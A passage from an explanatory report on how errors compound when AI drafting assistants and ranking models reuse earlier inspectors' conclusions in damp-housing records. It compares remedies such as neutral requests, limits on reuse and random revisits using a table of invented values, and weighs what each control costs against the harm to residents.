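The authority can also limit how old conclusions are reused. It could give the assistant that drafts a new report the observations from earlier visits, but not the causes that earlier inspectors chose. It could also train the ranking model only on cases in which a repair or a second inspection had confirmed the cause. That would leave far fewer training examples, and they would probably over-represent serious faults. These limits would also exclude some correct conclusions that might have corrected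 a later author's mistake.

Assistants' memories need similar treatment. One option is to store summaries of both speakers, which helped in the experiment by Bensal and colleagues. An employer that can't change what the software stores could turn memory off for report writing.

None of this brings in new facts about the wall. For that, someone has to visit a random sample of homes without first reading the file. In the growth model, if inspectors revisit a random tenth of homes each year and get the cause right, they correct about a tenth of the wrong entries, however many there are. This adds 0.10 to the correction rate, *c*. A database of 2,000 homes would need 200 visits a year.

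### Comparing the remedies

With the invented values used earlier, the share of wrong entries settles at 48%. The table starts from that level and changes one quantity at a time. Neutral requests would reduce new slant, and limits on old conclusions would reduce their influence. Repair forms, recalls and revisits would raise the correction rate. The last column repeats the long-run calculation for an organisation that rarely reuses its records.

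| Change | Wrong after 5 years | Wrong in the long run | Long run with little reuse (*a* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 48% | 19% |
| Halve new slant (*s*) | 46% | 42% | 11% |
| Halve the influence of old errors (*a*) | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| Double the correction rate (*c*) | 32% | 20% | 10% |
| All three | 23% | 7% | 5% |

Halving new slant does little in the first two columns, because by then most new errors come from old ones. But the ranking depends on the invented values. If *a* is below about 0.087, with *s* and *c* unchanged, halving new slant does more good than halving the influence of old errors. An organisation with a new database also has few old errors, so it may do best to start with the requests.

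Doubling the correction rate comes first in the table because the long-run level depends only on how large *s* and *a* are compared with *c*. Doubling *c* therefore has the same effect as halving both *s* and *a*, which works better than halving either one alone as long as records are reused at all. The table leaves out the effort each change takes. Adding a question to a form might halve the slant with almost no effort, whereas doubling the correction rate could take 200 visits a year.

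### When controls cost more than the harm

Checking sometimes takes more staff time than it is worth. If each revisit takes two hours, 200 visits a year take 400 hours. In the example with heavy reuse, the visits would eventually leave about 560 fewer wrong entries in the database at any time, which works out to roughly 40 minutes a year for each. If nobody reused the records and new slant spoiled only 0.2% of the right entries a year, about 2% of entries would be wrong without the visits and 1% with them. The same 400 hours would then leave only about 20 fewer wrong entries, or 20 hours a year for each.

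The objection is strongest for documents that few people reread and many people can correct, such as the minutes of a routine meeting. It also applies when a control uses up the time the assistant was meant to save. In the Manchester police trial, the drafting tool saved no measurable time, so in a department with the same result, any extra check would make reports take longer overall. That department might do better to let officers write the reports themselves. The authority could take the milder option of letting the assistant describe the flat and having the inspector fill in the cause.

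The objection is weakest where an entry decides what happens to someone, where other systems reuse it, or where years may pass before anyone finds the mistake. A damp report meets all three conditions. Some controls, such as a neutral question or a line on the repair form, also take so little effort that they are worthwhile even if they prevent very few errors. Revisits would also find mistakes that inspectors make without an assistant, so only part of their cost should be attributed to the software.

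Whether a check is worth doing also depends on whether the authority counts the harm to the people its decisions affect. Ms J's landlord saved money for a while by scheduling a mould wash instead of extensive works, and her household lived with the damp in the meantime. An authority that counts only its own staff's hours will conclude that many checks are too expensive.
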